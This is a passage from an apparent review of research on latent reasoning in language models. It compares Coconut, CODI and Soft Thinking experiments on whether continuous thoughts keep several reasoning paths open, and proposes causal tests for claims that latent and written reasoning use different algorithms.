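Cui and colleagues tested whether an improved Coconut model trained on school maths kept alternative lines of reasoning open. The model did the first few steps as latent thoughts, then wrote out the rest 100 times with random sampling. For comparison, a version that wrote out all its steps always chose the most likely tokens for the same number of steps before sampling began.

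| Steps before sampling | Regime for those steps | Average number of different next steps | At least one right answer in 100 | Majority answer right |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Latent | 18.8 | 82.3% | 44.2% |
| | Written | 3.7 | 62.2% | 44.1% |
| 3 | Latent | 20.0 | 75.7% | 40.0% |
| | Written | 2.7 | 48.3% | 42.7% |
| 5 | Latent | 15.8 | 69.1% | 39.4% |
| | Written | 1.3 | 44.1% | 43.6% |

Latent thoughts leave more continuations open than written steps do. But the same result could come from a vague state that doesn't represent any particular alternatives. A less certain model gives more varied answers, which makes it more likely that at least one of 100 attempts is right. A useful control would be to sample more randomly from the model that writes out its steps until its answers are equally varied, then compare how often each model gets at least one right.

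The number of possible next steps eventually falls as the model uses more thoughts. Cui and colleagues take this as evidence that the model prunes its options instead of running a breadth-first search. However, the counts alone can't distinguish the two, because the frontier of a breadth-first search can also shrink when branches end, as it does from two nodes to one in the example graph.

### The case against superposition

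Rizvi-Martel and colleagues tested three kinds of model and found signs of superposition in only one of them.

The first experiments used ordinary pretrained models and Soft Thinking, a method that feeds back a mixture of token vectors, weighted by their probabilities, instead of a single token. In QwQ-32B, the resulting hidden states were almost the same as those from the single most likely token. This was a weak test, because the mixtures were already close to single tokens. The next test therefore used mixtures with equal weights in another model, Pythia-1B. Its last layers still settled on a few tokens, which didn't happen in a model with random weights. The tendency developed gradually during pretraining.

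In GPT-2 fine-tuned with Coconut, the final answer had the highest probability from the start of the latent reasoning. When the model wrote out its steps, the next node on the path had the highest probability until the end, when the answer did. The latent version therefore seems to find the answer while processing the question and then copy it from one latent thought to the next, which fits the finding that it doesn't need these thoughts to answer.

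Only models trained from scratch behaved more as if they were searching. In their thoughts, the correct next node had the highest probability, and its wrong neighbours also kept some probability. But the two-layer model scored 13.8 percent without thoughts, far below guessing. As with the noise experiment, this suggests that the model couldn't give a proper answer without thoughts, so the drop exaggerates how much searching the thoughts did.

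Width also affected how much the models relied on their thoughts. Rizvi-Martel and colleagues compared models with about 15 million parameters each. With two layers and hidden states of 768 numbers, accuracy was 96.0 percent with thoughts and 30.9 percent without. With twelve layers and hidden states of 320 numbers, it was 72.4 percent with thoughts and 70.0 percent without, so the thoughts hardly helped. Models with hidden states of 64 numbers or fewer never exceeded 68.3 percent at any depth. This roughly matches the theory, whose construction uses three directions per token, or 120 for the 40-token vocabulary in these experiments.

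Aswal and colleagues object that patterns like these appear where they have no effect. They ran models on one question while restoring hidden states from the original question. On ProsQA, restoring the thoughts did not recover the original answer. On maths, for both versions of Coconut and for CODI, restoring all the thoughts together recovered it better than restoring the question did, but the thoughts rarely contained more than one intermediate result. So in these fine-tuned models, the frontier-like pattern appeared on ProsQA, where the thoughts hardly affected the answer, and was largely absent on maths, where they did affect it.

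Even on ProsQA, Coconut's thoughts had some connection to its answers. Aswal and colleagues found the directions in the thoughts that most affected the model's loss. Greatly amplifying these directions changed more answers than amplifying random ones did. The thoughts can therefore affect an answer without being necessary for it, possibly because another part of the network also computes the answer.

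The two sides disagree less than their titles suggest, because most of the positive evidence comes from small, wide models trained from scratch and most of the negative evidence comes from fine-tuned ones. But even in models trained from scratch, a spread of probabilities could reflect ordinary uncertainty about the next node. A direct test would edit the set of nodes in a thought. If the first thought contains B and E, removing B should stop the model from finding the path to D but not the path to F. Removing E should leave the path to D intact.

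### What would justify the words "different algorithm"

For two regimes, the claim needs four results:

- The models give different answers on problems chosen to separate the proposed algorithms, with length and format held constant.
- Changing a hidden state produces the particular wrong answer that the proposed algorithm predicts, and only at the steps where it should.
- The other model fails this test and passes one for its own proposed algorithm.
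- The difference appears in repeated training runs.

Cheng and Zhang's comparison of the bottleneck and pause-token models comes closest to showing that two regimes use different algorithms. The bottleneck model passes the transplant test, while the pause-token model fails it and responds to the candidates' in-degrees as expected if it used a shortcut. It is reasonable to conclude that these two trained models use different algorithms, but it is unclear whether every training run would learn the same pair.

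It is harder to attribute the difference to feedback alone, because the bottleneck model also loses access to the question, and the better-matched full-latent model gave less clear transplant results. The claim that written and latent reasoning use different algorithms has only partial support, because Cheng and Zhang didn't run the transplant test on the written model, and that model may have failed because its proofs are longer.

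Other studies meet parts of the standard. Liang and Pan give strong causal evidence about an intermediate value, but only for CODI. The odd and even test by Matsutani and colleagues gives excellent behavioural evidence about written reasoning but doesn't test hidden states. Li and colleagues used both answers and probes to distinguish two algorithms, but they did so in models of the same regime. A difference in algorithm between two models therefore need not come from their regimes.

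For fine-tuned models on ProsQA, however, the comparison by Aswal and colleagues gives no reason to think that feedback led Coconut to learn a different algorithm from the model with learned blanks, though it doesn't prove that the two use the same one.
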